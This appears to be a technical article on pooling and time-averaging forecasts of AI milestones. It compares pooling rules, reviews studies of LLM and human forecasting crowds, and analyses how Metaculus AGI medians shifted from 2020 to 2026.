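v = (r − w × a) / (1 − w) = (2037 − 0.7 × 2040) / 0.3 = 2030

The answer is very sensitive to the assumed weight, as the table shows.

| Assumed weight on the crowd | Model's own view, if it reports 2037 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2034 |
| 60% | Mid-2032 |
| 70% | 2030 |
| 80% | 2025 |

Rounding the reported date also affects the recovered date. If the earlier estimate has a weight of 70%, an error of one year in the reported date changes the recovered date by more than three years.

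The right weight to give a model's forecast alongside the market price is seldom known. Estimating it from past forecasts works poorly because the forecasts and prices tend to move together, so their effects are hard to separate. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* split the questions into random halves and estimated each model's weight from each half. The two rankings of models by weight had a correlation of only 0.22, compared with 0.87 for rankings by Brier score. For long-range AI milestones, there are hardly any outcomes from which to estimate the weight.

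An analyst can instead show the model different crowd dates and see how its answer changes. If moving the crowd's date from 2040 to 2050 moves the model's answer from 2037 to 2044, the weight on the crowd's date is 70%. This method doesn't require knowing any outcomes, but the weight may be lower when the date shown is implausible or conflicts with information the model already has.

A simpler method is to ask for the model's forecast before showing it the crowd's, then ask again and keep both answers. Even the first answer may not be independent, because the model may have learned the crowd's date in training.

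## Pooling forecasts from machines and people

Suppose a language model gives an AI milestone a 5% chance of being reached by the end of 2028, and a panel of people gives it 40%. Getting a single figure requires pooling the two forecasts, and the result depends on the pooling rule. Pooling combines answers that different forecasters give at about the same time, unlike a rolling average, which combines successive answers.

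### Rules for combining probabilities

The mean is the sum of the forecasts divided by the number of forecasts. Here it is 22.5%. The median is the middle forecast when they are put in order. With only two forecasts, the median is halfway between them, so it is also 22.5%.

The geometric mean of odds works on odds instead of probabilities. To calculate it for n forecasts, we multiply their odds, take the nth root and turn the result back into a probability. A forecast of 5% is odds of 0.0526, and 40% is odds of 0.667:

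√(0.0526 × 0.667) ≈ 0.187

0.187 / (1 + 0.187) ≈ 15.8%

Averaging the log odds, the scale used in Platt scaling, gives the same answer. The table adds a third forecaster to show where the rules give different answers.

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 40% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 15.8% |
| 5%, 10%, 40% | 18.3% | 10% | 13.6% |
| 0.1%, 10%, 40% | 16.7% | 10% | 4.0% |

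The mean is the right answer if one of the forecasters has the correct view of AI and we have no idea which. There is then a half chance that the probability is 5% and a half chance that it is 40%, which makes 22.5%. The mean also has a guarantee under the Brier score:

Brier score of the mean = average Brier score of the forecasters − average squared distance of their forecasts from the mean

If the milestone arrives in time, the two forecasts score 0.903 and 0.360, an average of 0.631, while the mean forecast scores 0.601. If it doesn't, the mean forecast again beats the average score by 0.031. So the mean forecast never scores worse than picking a forecaster at random would on average, though it can easily score worse than the better forecaster. Douven (2026) points out in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* that the formula doesn't imply that a more varied crowd is more accurate. Adding a forecaster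 with wild forecasts increases the spread, but it usually increases the average error too.

The argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether we pool forecasts before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose both forecasters read about a result that doubles their odds of the milestone, raising their forecasts from 5% to 9.5% and from 40% to 57.1%. The geometric mean rises from 15.8% to 27.3%, which is what we would get by doubling the odds of the original pooled forecast. The ordinary mean rises from 22.5% to 33.3%, but doubling the odds of 22.5% gives 36.7%.

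The geometric mean is also sensitive to the difference between 1% and 0.1%, which barely affects the ordinary mean. This is useful if the forecaster who answered 0.1% had good reasons, but harmful if the answer came from a bot that misread the question. A single forecast of exactly 0% makes the pooled forecast 0%, regardless of the other forecasts.

The median is the safest rule against such mistakes. In the table, changing the lowest forecast from 5% to 0.1% leaves the median at 10%. But the median discards useful information when the outlying forecaster knows something the others don't.

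Another option is to give more weight to forecasters with better records. If their errors are independent, the best weights in a mean are proportional to 1/σ², where σ is the typical size of a forecaster's errors, so someone whose errors are half as large should get four times the weight. When errors are correlated, the best weight for a forecaster can be negative. For example, if one forecaster's errors are twice as large as another's and the correlation between them is 0.8, the best weights are 133% on the better forecaster and −33% on the worse one. The two tend to miss in the same direction, and the worse one misses by more, so the difference between their forecasts suggests which way the better one has missed.

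### Extremizing

Extremizing moves a pooled forecast away from 50%, usually by multiplying its log odds by a number above 1. It is appropriate when forecasters hold different pieces of evidence. Suppose two people start at 50%, each learns an independent fact, and each ends at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Someone who knew both facts would have odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, but the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds all give 80%. If both people had learned the same fact, 80% would be correct. Language models are trained on much of the same text, so extremizing may improve their pooled forecasts less than those of people with different jobs and sources.

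Extremizing can also move a forecast in the wrong direction. Suppose the base rate is 20%, and independent facts raise each of two forecasters to 40%. Together, those facts justify 64%, but doubling the log odds of 40% lowers it to 31%, because 40% is below 50%. Extremizing should instead move the forecast away from the base rate. This matters for AI milestones because the starting probability for any given year is often low, so a forecaster who has seen evidence in favour and doubled it can still be below 50%.

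### Shared errors

Pooling helps because some errors cancel, and errors that forecasters share do not. Suppose n forecasters each have errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their mean is the sum of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², divided by n²:

variance = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Adding more models shrinks (1 − ρ)/n towards zero but leaves ρ unchanged. At ρ = 0.6, the mean of twelve models has a variance of 0.633σ², the same as the mean of about 1.6 independent models (1/0.633 ≈ 1.6). Five models are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to about 1.7.

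Adding a forecaster whose errors differ from the models' helps far more than adding another model. Suppose a human panel is only as accurate as one of the models, but its errors have a correlation of 0.2 with each model's. Giving the panel half the weight and the twelve models the other half lowers the variance to 0.51σ², whereas adding more models alone could not lower it below 0.6σ². The correlations of 0.6 and 0.2 are illustrative, and 0.2 may be too low for AI milestones, because models are trained on people's forecasts and many people now consult models.

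The formula also covers only errors that vary from question to question. If every model leans towards Yes, their mean leans just as far.

### Twelve models and a human crowd

*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of a machine crowd, though the models it used, such as GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, are now dated. Between October 2023 and January 2024, the researchers put 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament to twelve models, on topics ranging from interest rates to literary prizes and Indian air quality. They asked each model each question three times, within 48 hours of the question opening, and took the median of all the answers.

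| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0.15 |
| Human crowd | 0.19 |
| Median of the twelve models | 0.20 |
| Average score of a single model | 0.23 |
| Always answering 50% | 0.25 |

The machine crowd was significantly better than answering 50% (p = 0.026) and not significantly different from the human crowd (p = 0.85), but the second result is weak evidence that the two crowds are equally accurate. Schoenegger and colleagues also tested whether the two crowds' scores were close, but they counted any difference below 0.081 as close, and the machine crowd's lead over answering 50% was smaller than that. They also compared the crowds as if each had answered different questions. Matching the scores question by question would normally have made the test more sensitive.

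The human crowd was weaker than its size suggests. Although 925 people made at least one forecast during the tournament, the researchers recorded the human median at about the time the models answered, often within two days of a question opening. Many of those people would not have forecast that question yet, and those who had would not have seen later news.

As expected, the models' pooled forecasts were better than a typical model's, but GPT-4's own forecasts were better still. This doesn't prove that the other eleven models contributed nothing, because with only 31 questions, the only clear difference between models was that Cohere's Coral, which scored 0.38, did worse than several others. Nobody had much reason in advance to trust GPT-4 over the group, since it had failed to beat answering 50% in an earlier tournament.

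The models in the test also shared a bias toward Yes. Their median answer was 60% and their average was 57%, but only 14 of the 31 questions (45%) resolved Yes. Schoenegger and colleagues compare this to some people's habit of agreeing with survey questions regardless of content.

### Showing the human forecast or averaging it

In a second experiment on the same questions, Schoenegger and colleagues asked GPT-4 and Claude 2 for a forecast, then told them the human median and invited them to revise. The researchers reminded the models in the prompt that crowds are hard to beat but sometimes wrong.

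| Model | First forecast | After seeing the human median | Simple average of first forecast and human median |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Claude 2 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Both models' forecasts improved after they were shown the human forecast, and they moved further when they had started further from it. Simply averaging a model's first forecast with the human one did slightly better. The reported p-values for that difference, 0.011 and 0.001, are probably too small, because the analysis treated three answers to the same question as independent. The result is still useful for pooling forecasts, since averaging is easy and keeps the model's first answer separate. Averaging the revised forecast with the human one would count the human forecast twice, because the revision already reflects it.

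It is less clear that the models added anything to the human median. By the Brier formula above for the mean, the average would beat the human forecast alone only if the model's first answers typically differed from it by more than about 28 percentage points for GPT-4, or 40 for Claude 2. GPT-4 might have differed that much, but Claude 2 probably did not. The experiment is therefore better evidence that averaging the two forecasts beats showing the model the human median than that adding these models to a human crowd helps at all.

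### Fifteen models and a prediction market

Douven's July 2026 study used newer models and a harder comparison. Fifteen models, from the small Mistral 7B to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, estimated probabilities for questions from the play-money market Manifold, without searching the web. On the main set of 208 questions, the average of the models' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.266 (lower is better), slightly better than the best single model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 0.273, but worse than always answering 50%. The market price scored 0.132, about half the models' average.

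Douven sees no conflict with the earlier study. Schoenegger and colleagues compared models with a tournament crowd at a single moment, whereas a market price comes from traders who choose the questions they know about, bet repeatedly and react to each other. To keep traders from benefiting from later news, Douven compared each model with the market price on the date the model's training data ended. For the mean of all the models, he used the latest of those dates, in August 2025.

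That adjustment removes less of the advantage than it seems to. About 156 of the 208 questions had resolved by August 2025, and for those the "matched" price is the last one before the market closed, when traders often had nearly all the relevant information. The outcomes could have been in the models' training data, but the models seem to have retained them poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.6's forecasts were on the right side of 50% for only 70% of those resolved questions.

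OpenAI's three models offer a fairer comparison, because their training data ended in September 2024, when only 27 of the questions had resolved. The market price on that date scored 0.204, clearly better than the models, which scored between 0.328 and 0.347. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, which is also better than the models. A lack of the traders' knowledge might explain a score near 0.25, but a score of 0.34 requires confident mistakes, so overconfidence probably accounts for a large part of the gap.

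The two studies also used different prompts. Schoenegger and colleagues supplied the background and resolution criteria and told the models to weigh base rates and reasons on both sides. Three of their models could also search the web. Douven turned each question into a single statement and asked the models to think briefly. These differences may explain why models from 2023 beat 50% in the older study while much stronger models fell short of it in the newer one.

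### Learned weights

Douven compared pooling rules on 94 questions that resolved after every model's training cutoff. Besides the usual averages, he tested two methods trained on 160 earlier questions to combine the models' forecasts. Logistic regression gives each model a fixed weight, while a small neural network can also account for interactions between models.

| Method | Brier score on 94 questions |
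|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.241 |
| Always answering 50% | 0.250 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Mean | 0.313 |
| Median | 0.343 |

The geometric mean of odds did worse than the median. Douven suggests that the ordinary mean captured more information because the models' answers varied continuously. Overconfidence is a simpler explanation. The ordinary mean usually stays closer to 50% than the geometric mean does, and any rule that pulled these forecasts towards 50% would have helped. No pooling rule is best for every crowd, and in AIA Forecaster, where the pooled forecasts were too cautious, moving them away from 50% helped.

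Learning the weights also improved how well the pooled forecasts ranked the questions. The mean of the models had an AUC of 0.498, no better than chance, while logistic regression reached 0.633. Nine of the 15 models received negative weights. Models whose errors differed more from the others' tended to get weights further from zero (a correlation of 0.48), but weight had almost no link with accuracy. Douven concludes that the method uses differences in error instead of picking out the best models. This is plausible, but with only 15 models, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

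He also searched for a simple formula to approximate the neural network. The simplest useful one subtracts Claude Haiku 4.5's probability from Gemini Pro's and applies the logistic function to the difference. It scored 0.243 on the 94 questions, nearly matching logistic regression. But the difference between two probabilities is always between −1 and 1, so the formula's forecasts are always between 27% and 73%. Much of its advantage over the ordinary mean must come from avoiding extreme forecasts.

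Weighting models by their past accuracy can be unreliable. In the study, the models' ranking on the 208 main questions had a correlation of only 0.53 with their ranking on the 94 later ones. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second to ninth, and the small LLaMA 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth. Some of this is chance, but models with recent training data had also been more accurate on questions whose outcomes could have been in that data. Weights from a backtest can therefore favor models for remembering outcomes, which does not help them forecast future milestones.

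### How many bots to pool

The bots in FutureEval, the Metaculus tournament described earlier, do their own research. Wilson reports that in summer 2026 the team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the Pros, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The larger team's score means that it typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 11% lower than the Pros did.

More detailed results from the previous season show the same pattern. The top bot alone scored −4.51, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The team of four scored best, but the differences between these small teams could easily be due to luck. Scores got worse as teams grew beyond ten bots, then levelled off at about 50 bots.

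The variance formula can't explain a decline, because it assumes that all forecasters are equally accurate, while in practice each extra bot ranks lower than the ones before it. Suppose a good bot's errors have a variance of 1, a weaker bot's errors are twice as large, and the two sets of errors have a correlation of 0.5. The mean of the two forecasts then has an error variance of 1.75, so the good bot does better alone. The median protects a team from a few bad members, but not from a majority that makes similar mistakes. In spring, more than a third of the bots were Metaculus's own, and most of those used the same prompt and the same news service.

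A better approach is to choose a few strong forecasters that make different mistakes. Nostreambot, the highest-placed open-source bot in spring 2026, takes the median of several leading models and includes Grok because its errors are less like the others'. In its own backtests, the forecasting company Mantic got the best results by combining Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and a smaller open model it had trained for forecasting.

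Averaging several runs of one model corrects only some of its errors. Alur and colleagues found single runs unstable, because an agent might miss a key fact, use the wrong base rate or occasionally produce an odd answer. Averaging reduces these errors, and many complex methods did no better than a simple average. But if the model is wrong about how fast AI is progressing, every run will probably repeat the mistake.

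### Combining machines with markets and people

A machine forecast can improve a pool even if it is less accurate than the human forecast, as long as their errors are different enough. For example, Alur and colleagues found that a weighted mix of AIA Forecaster and the market price beat the price alone, although the system by itself did slightly worse than the market. But the ForecastBench models discussed in the section on anchoring added almost nothing to the market price, probably because most of them did no research of their own.

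Outsiders can't always tell what a machine forecaster adds to a pool. Good Judgment complains that nobody has explored whether the top systems on ForecastBench forecast independently or are "aggregating market prices with extra steps". If they mainly aggregate prices, pooling them with the market adds little. Developers could help outsiders check by publishing forecasts their systems made with and without access to prices.

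These tests all concern world events with short deadlines. No scored test of pooled human and machine forecasts seems to exist for AI milestones. Markets on those milestones are thinner, people have often predicted dates that were too late, and people and models may make the same mistake about the pace of progress.

### Averaging dates

When pooling forecasts of dates, we can also choose whether to average the forecasters' median dates or their whole distributions. Suppose forecaster A is sure that a milestone will arrive between the start of 2028 and the start of 2032, with every date equally likely. Forecaster B spreads the probability evenly from 2030 to 2090. Their medians are 2030 and 2060, which average to 2045.

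To average the distributions, we take the mean of the two cumulative curves at each date:

F(t) = ½[F_A(t) + F_B(t)]

By the start of 2032, A's curve has reached 100% and B's has reached 3%, so the pooled probability is 52%. The pooled median is therefore in late 2031, more than 13 years before the average of the medians. A confident forecaster strongly affects the pooled median because their probability is concentrated in a few years.

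Averaging the medians is part of a different method, which averages every quantile. The two 25% points, 2029 and 2045, average to 2037, and the two 75% points average to 2053. This gives only a 9% chance of arrival by the start of 2032, although A is certain of it and has half the weight. Averaging quantiles can be reasonable when forecasters understand the problem the same way and differ a little in their estimates. If they disagree about how AI progress works, averaging the curves is better because the combined forecast still gives weight to both views. Metaculus averages distributions when it combines forecasts on numerical questions.

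### Forecasters who answer "never"

Analysts who average medians have to either leave out a forecaster who thinks the milestone will probably never arrive or invent a date for that person. Suppose two forecasters have medians of 2035 and 2045, and a third gives the milestone a 30% chance of ever arriving. Leaving out the third gives an average of 2040, which represents only the people who expect the milestone to happen.

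Averaging the curves avoids this, because a curve can level off below 100%, and the remainder is the probability of "never". If the three forecasters give probabilities of 85%, 55% and 10% by 2050, the pooled probability is 50%, and the pooled median is 2050. If the third forecaster had stronger doubts, or more people shared them, the pooled curve might never reach 50%. It would then have no median, and the accurate summary would be a probability by some date.

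The geometric mean of odds needs more care because a curve that reaches 100% has infinite odds. This would force the pooled forecast to 100%, even if other forecasters gave some chance that the milestone never happens. Before using this rule, analysts have to keep every forecast slightly away from 0% and 100%, and the result can depend on how far.

Analysts also have to convert conditional forecasts, such as the LEAP experts' median of 2050 for AGI, into overall probabilities before pooling them.

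### Forecasts of different milestones

Pooling forecasts of different milestones doesn't produce a meaningful forecast, whichever pooling rule is used. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in about 2027, and the LEAP experts' forecasts imply an overall median for AGI of about 2057. The average is 2042, but it is not a forecast of either milestone. Even if every forecaster agreed on both dates, the average would still be 2042, and the 30-year gap would look like disagreement. Adding another forecast of either milestone would also move the average, even if nobody had changed their mind.

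It is better to pool forecasts separately for each definition of a milestone. If reaching one milestone guarantees reaching another, a forecast of the first sets a lower limit on forecasts of the second, but it should not be averaged with them. For example, anyone who gives AI a 30% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2040 should give it at least a 30% chance of outperforming them at every non-physical task by then.

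### Epoch AI's medians of 2089 and 2045

A literature review by Epoch AI shows several of these problems in practice. It covers forecasts of transformative or general AI from before the recent acceleration, including a Metaculus forecast from October 2022, so its dates are of historical interest. The review distinguishes forecasts made with explicit models, such as Ajeya Cotra's estimate based on the computing power of biological brains and evolution, from forecasts based on people's overall judgement. Epoch AI's staff weighted each forecast by how much they trusted it.

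Epoch AI pooled the model-based forecasts using a weighted mean of probabilities, which gave a median of 2089, and the judgement-based forecasts using a weighted geometric mean of odds, which gave a median of 2045. The 44-year difference can't be attributed to the pooling rule alone, because the two sets contain different forecasts. Applying both rules to each set, using the rounded figures in Epoch AI's table, separates the two effects.

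| Forecasts | By 2050, mean | By 2050, geometric mean of odds | By 2100, mean | By 2100, geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based | 29% | 24% | 51% | 51% |
| Judgement-based | 57% | 57% | 85% | 88% |

Epoch AI's own figures for the model-based mean differ slightly, at 27% and 54%, probably because it fitted curves to each forecast before averaging. Either way, the rule changes the probabilities by a few points, while the choice of forecasts changes them by about 30. Almost all of the gap between 2089 and 2045 therefore comes from the choice of forecasts.

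The average also depends on how much weight each model gets. One staff member gave 42% to Cotra's model and 50% to Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors", which estimates the chance of success mainly from how long researchers have tried without succeeding. Another gave them 83% and 8%. The first set of weights implies a 26% chance of transformative AI by 2050, and the second implies 41%. Epoch AI warns that the pooling method affects its averages even more than the weights do, but at 2050 the weights have the larger effect. The method could matter more for very late dates. The model-based average does not reach 90% until the year 3022, because some of the models assign a large probability to a wait of many centuries.

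Three of the five model-based forecasts have medians after 2100, one of them after 3000. Averaging the medians would therefore have been useless, but averaging the curves still gave an answer.

Epoch AI cautions that the forecasts don't all define AI's arrival in the same way. One of the models estimates when scientists could simulate a whole human brain on a computer, which is not a direct forecast of AI, but it had only 3% of the weight and so had little effect on the pooled forecast. Among the judgement-based forecasts, Samotsvety's team predicted when AI would pass a demanding Turing test, while the AI Impacts survey asked about machines that could outperform people at every task.

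It would not make sense to average 2089 and 2045 either. The judgement-based set includes Cotra's personal forecast, which is an update of her own model, and Holden Karnofsky's, which draws on several of the models in the other set. A combined average would count those models twice, once directly and once through the personal forecasts based on them.

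## Rolling averages of forecasts over time

A language model asked every month when AGI will arrive will give dates that vary, partly because it can answer the same question differently each time. A rolling average of the most recent answers smooths the series, but it lags when the forecast changes because it still includes older answers.

### Simple and exponential averages

A simple rolling average gives equal weight to each of the last n readings, where xₜ is the newest:

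Aₜ = (xₜ + xₜ₋₁ + … + xₜ₋ₙ₊₁) / n

In a rolling average of n readings, the newest has an age of 0 and the oldest has an age of n − 1, so their mean age is (n − 1)/2. A 12-month average of monthly readings therefore uses readings that are 5.5 months old on average.

An exponentially weighted average never drops a reading completely, but gives it less weight as it ages. Yohou's *exponential_decay_weight*, a function in a software library for time series, uses this formula:

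weight = exp(−ln 2 × age / half-life)

With a half-life of three months, a reading from three months ago counts half as much as the newest one, and a reading from six months ago counts a quarter as much. The same kind of average can also be calculated one reading at a time:

Eₜ = αxₜ + (1 − α)Eₜ₋₁

The mean age is now (1 − α)/α. Setting α to 2/(n + 1) gives the same mean age as a simple average of n readings and removes the same amount of random noise. For n = 12, α is about 0.15, which gives a half-life of about four months.

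Suppose a monthly forecast has been 2033 for a long time, then drops to 2029 and stays there.

| Months at 2029 | Simple 12-month average | Exponential average with the same mean age |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2033.0 | 2033.0 |
| 3 | 2032.0 | 2031.4 |
| 6 | 2031.0 | 2030.5 |
| 12 | 2029.0 | 2029.5 |

After six months, the simple average is still 2031, a date the forecaster never gave. The exponential average responds faster at first, but after a year it is still half a year too late.

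### Choosing the window

A longer window removes more noise but adds more delay. Suppose each reading has an independent random error of typical size σ, while the underlying forecast drifts steadily by d per reading. Averaging n readings cuts the variance of the noise to σ²/n. The average also lags behind by the drift multiplied by the mean age of the readings, so the expected squared error is:

error = σ²/n + d²((n − 1)/2)²

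The table gives the square root of this, in years, for monthly readings with σ = 2 years.

| Readings in the average | Drift of 0.1 year per month | Drift of 0.3 year per month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 1.2 | 3.5 |

With the slower drift, the best window is ten readings, though eight to twelve are nearly as good. With the faster drift, the best window is five readings, and a two-year average is worse than no average. In general, the best window length n is close to the solution of n²(n − 1) = 2σ²/d².

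Like pooling, averaging over time can't remove an error that every forecast shares. An 18-month average of the forecasts that Todd reviewed would still have underestimated AI progress, and its lag would have added to the error whenever the forecast dates were moving earlier.

### Predictable revisions

A rational forecast should already include any change that the forecaster can foresee. Someone who gives a milestone a 30% chance today, but is sure to give it 40% next month, already has reason to give it 40%. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might give later, weighted by how likely each one is. If a test result due next week will either raise the 30% to 50% or lower it to 20%, the forecaster must think the good result has a one-in-three chance, because ⅓ × 50% + ⅔ × 20% = 30%.

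A rolling average breaks this rule whenever its newest readings differ from its oldest. When a new reading comes in, the oldest one drops out, so the average changes by:

(xₜ₊₁ − xₜ₋ₙ₊₁) / n

If the best guess for the next reading is the newest one, the expected change in the rolling average is the newest reading minus the oldest, divided by the number of readings, n. For a 12-month average, six months after the drop from 2033 to 2029, this is −4/12 of a year. The average will move four months earlier every month for another six months. Anyone who can see the readings knows this in advance, so it makes sense for them to use 2029 straight away.

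But a noisy series of single readings also moves predictably. If a model usually answers about 2035 and answers 2029 one month, its next answer will probably be later. Some averaging removes this predictable movement, but too much creates the other kind. The error formula has the same trade-off.

We can check whether a series of probability forecasts moves more than it should. If a forecaster starts at probability p and updates rationally, the squared changes up to the question's resolution should on average add up to p(1 − p). For a starting forecast of 12%, that is 0.106. If a model's view stays the same but its monthly answers vary around 12% with a standard deviation of five percentage points, the average squared monthly change is 2 × 0.05², or 0.005. The total would then reach 0.106 in about 21 months, even though the model had learned nothing. A series that moves this much probably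 contains noise worth averaging out.

The rule is less strict for median dates. If a milestone has a constant 10% chance of arriving each year, the median date is always about 6.6 years away, so it moves a month later for every month the milestone doesn't arrive. That shift is predictable but not a mistake, because the milestone could have arrived instead.

### How Metaculus weights recent forecasts

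Metaculus averages over people and time at once. It keeps only each person's latest forecast and numbers these forecasts from the oldest (1) to the newest (N). It then takes their median, weighting forecast n in proportion to e^√n. According to Metaculus, about √N people have to forecast or update to change the result substantially.

The question on the first general AI system has about 1,900 forecasters, so √N is about 44. If all their forecasts still stand, the newest 60 have half the total weight and the newest 200 have about 91%. A forecast halfway down the list has about three millionths of the newest one's weight.

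This rule measures a forecast's age by the number of newer forecasts rather than in months, so the median reflects a shorter period when forecasts arrive faster. The general AI question gained about 25 new forecasters a month in the year to February 2026. At that rate, the newest 60 forecasts go back less than two and a half months, and updates from existing forecasters shorten the period further. A 12-month average of the Metaculus median would therefore smooth a series that Metaculus has already smoothed, and the two delays would add up.

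Metaculus also withdraws forecasts that users haven't renewed, by default after 10% of a question's lifetime. This removes stale forecasts on most questions, but the general AI question runs from August 2020 to December 2199, so 10% is about 18 years, and only the weighting limits the influence of old forecasts. Bots' forecasts don't count towards the crowd's figure unless a question is marked as including them.

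Weighting by recency seems to improve accuracy. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* tested several pooling rules on 899 resolved Metaculus questions, with and without Metaculus's recency weights. The weights improved the Brier score of the mean forecast from 0.138 to 0.122. Without weights, switching from the mean probability to the mean log odds improved it only to 0.130. This evidence comes from yes-or-no questions that had already resolved, and old forecasts may become outdated more slowly on a question about the 2030s.

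### Metaculus's AGI dates since 2020

The table below shows how the general AI median has changed, using scattered readings rather than a complete history. Some of the readings come from Longterm Wiki, a reference site that stores copies of the pages it cites.

| Date of reading | Median date | Approximate years away | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2070 | 50 | 80,000 Hours |
| October 2022 | 2039 | 17 | Epoch AI |
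| December 2024 | January 2032 | 7 | Metaculus |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | 5 | Metaculus |
| 26 February 2026 | April 2033 | 7 | Longterm Wiki |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | 6.5 | Longterm Wiki |
| 20 March 2026 | August 2032 | 6.4 | Longterm Wiki |
| July 2026 | November 2030 | 4.3 | Metaculus |

The median moved about 0.3 years per month between October 2022 and December 2024, and about 0.5 years per month between February and July 2026. At those speeds, the error formula gives a best window of only four or five months, even if the readings have two years of random noise. A median of hundreds of forecasts should be less noisy, so the best window would be shorter.

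Between February and July 2026, a 12-month average of the crowd's median would have moved five months later, from about October 2031 to about March 2032, while the median itself moved 29 months earlier. This is because the average still included the later dates forecast the previous winter. These figures assume that the median moved in a straight line between readings. The true path may have been less regular, which would change the size of the effect.

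The size of the change also depends on the starting month. 80,000 Hours describes the median as rising by two years in the year to February 2026. The rise was three years from the February 2025 reading, but only 15 months from the reading two months earlier. Averaging readings over two or three months would make such comparisons less sensitive to the month chosen.

The drop between December 2024 and February 2025 may have come from new forecasters rather than from existing ones changing their minds. The number of forecasters rose from 1,437 to 1,499 between those two readings. Under Metaculus's rule, the newest 62 forecasts would have had about 56% of the weight, so the newcomers could have moved the median by themselves if few existing forecasters updated. News is another likely cause, since OpenAI announced o3 around that time. A crowd's forecast can also move when someone leaves. In an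 example from Metaculus, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%. When the one at 60% withdraws, the crowd's forecast falls from 60% to 50%, although the other two haven't changed theirs.

Averaging only the medians would also hide how the crowd's forecast narrowed. Between February 2025 and July 2026, the median moved seven months later, from April to November 2030. But the 25% point moved later, from October 2026 to March 2028, and the 75% point moved earlier, from April 2038 to October 2036. The crowd had come to think that both arrival within the next year or two and a long wait were less likely. Averaging the cumulative curves, as in the pooling of dates, would keep this information.

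### Years away and calendar dates

80,000 Hours charts the Metaculus forecast in years away, and these figures behave differently from calendar dates when averaged. A forecast made six months ago that AGI was five years away refers to a date four and a half years from now. Averaging the "years away" figures and adding the result to today's date treats all the old forecasts as if people had made them today. The result is later than the average calendar date by exactly the mean age of the readings:

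today + average years away = average calendar date + mean age

For a 12-month window, averaging calendar dates gives a result 5.5 months earlier than averaging "years away". If a forecaster has said 2033 every month for a year, the calendar average is correctly 2033, and the "years away" average is 5.5 months too late. If the forecaster has instead said "five years away" every month, the "years away" average is correct and the calendar average is 5.5 months too early.

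The size of a revision also depends on whether the forecast is given as years remaining or as a calendar date. From February 2025 to February 2026, the Metaculus median rose by two years when measured as time remaining, from about five years to about seven, but the forecast date moved three years later.

Averaging forecasts as years away can hide delays in the predicted date. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* complains that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted something like AGI in two to three years and was still predicting two to three years 20 months later. That is a 20-month delay in the predicted date, but a chart of years away would show a flat line. The delay is only weak evidence against the first forecast. If AGI had the same chance of arriving each month and the median wait was two and a half years, there would be a 63% chance of still waiting after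 20 months.

### FutureSearch's tracker

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* charts the forecasts of 15 people and groups from 2023 to April 2026, including the Metaculus crowd and FutureSearch itself. It treats them all as forecasts of when AI will be able to do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. FutureSearch admits that this fits some of the forecasts only loosely, because those forecasters used other definitions.

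Between 2023 and early 2025, most of the forecasters moved their dates earlier. Later in 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus crowd all moved theirs later, and only Todd moved his earlier. From January to April 2026, everyone who updated their forecast moved it earlier.

The forecasters often moved together, but they were reading the same news, and rational forecasters who learn the same surprising fact will all move the same way. This breaks the rule against predictable revisions only if someone could have known the direction beforehand. The direction reversed twice, so expecting the last trend to continue would have failed both times. A FutureSearch forecaster comes closer to admitting a fault, writing that "Good Bayesians shouldn't be able to predict which direction they will update". The forecaster then admits to having a fair idea of where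 their own forecast will go next, which means that it should already have moved there.

The tracker is too coarse to test this properly. To make the pattern easier to see, it rounds the date of every forecast to one of four points: about 2023, early 2025, late 2025 and April 2026. Some forecasts plotted as "late 2025" were made in January 2026, which blurs the boundary between the period when forecasters gave later dates and the period when they gave earlier ones. A rolling average over three or four such points would mostly reflect the rounding. FutureSearch plots each forecaster's predictions separately instead of averaging them, so the reversals remain visible.

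### Random variation, news and changes of model

Asking a language model the same question many times in one day reduces random variation faster than averaging its forecasts over time. The questions can be asked in separate conversations so that the model can't anchor on its earlier answers. If its answers have a standard deviation of about two years, the mean of 16 answers has a standard error of about half a year (2/√16) and no lag. A rolling average makes more sense for people, who won't give 16 independent answers in a day, or for variation that lasts longer than a day, such as changes in search results.

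When news changes a forecast, that change is the useful part of the series, and a long rolling average hides it for months. Even a single survey can mix old and new information. METR's Mythos result came out shortly before the Forecasting Research Institute closed its spring 2026 survey, so the survey's median combines forecasts from people who could have known the result with forecasts from people who could not.

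*Kairosis* (2024) describes a way to average forecasts while limiting the influence of those made before important news. The method estimates when the forecasts on a question last changed, then weights each forecast by the probability that it was made after that change. If there is an 80% chance that the last change came in April and a 20% chance that it came in January, forecasts made since April get full weight, those made between January and April get 20%, and older ones get none. The final forecast is the weighted median. The method did better than standard ones on questions from geopolitical forecasting tournaments, where many people forecast the same event. A monthly series from one language model might have too few forecasts for the method to distinguish a change from noise.

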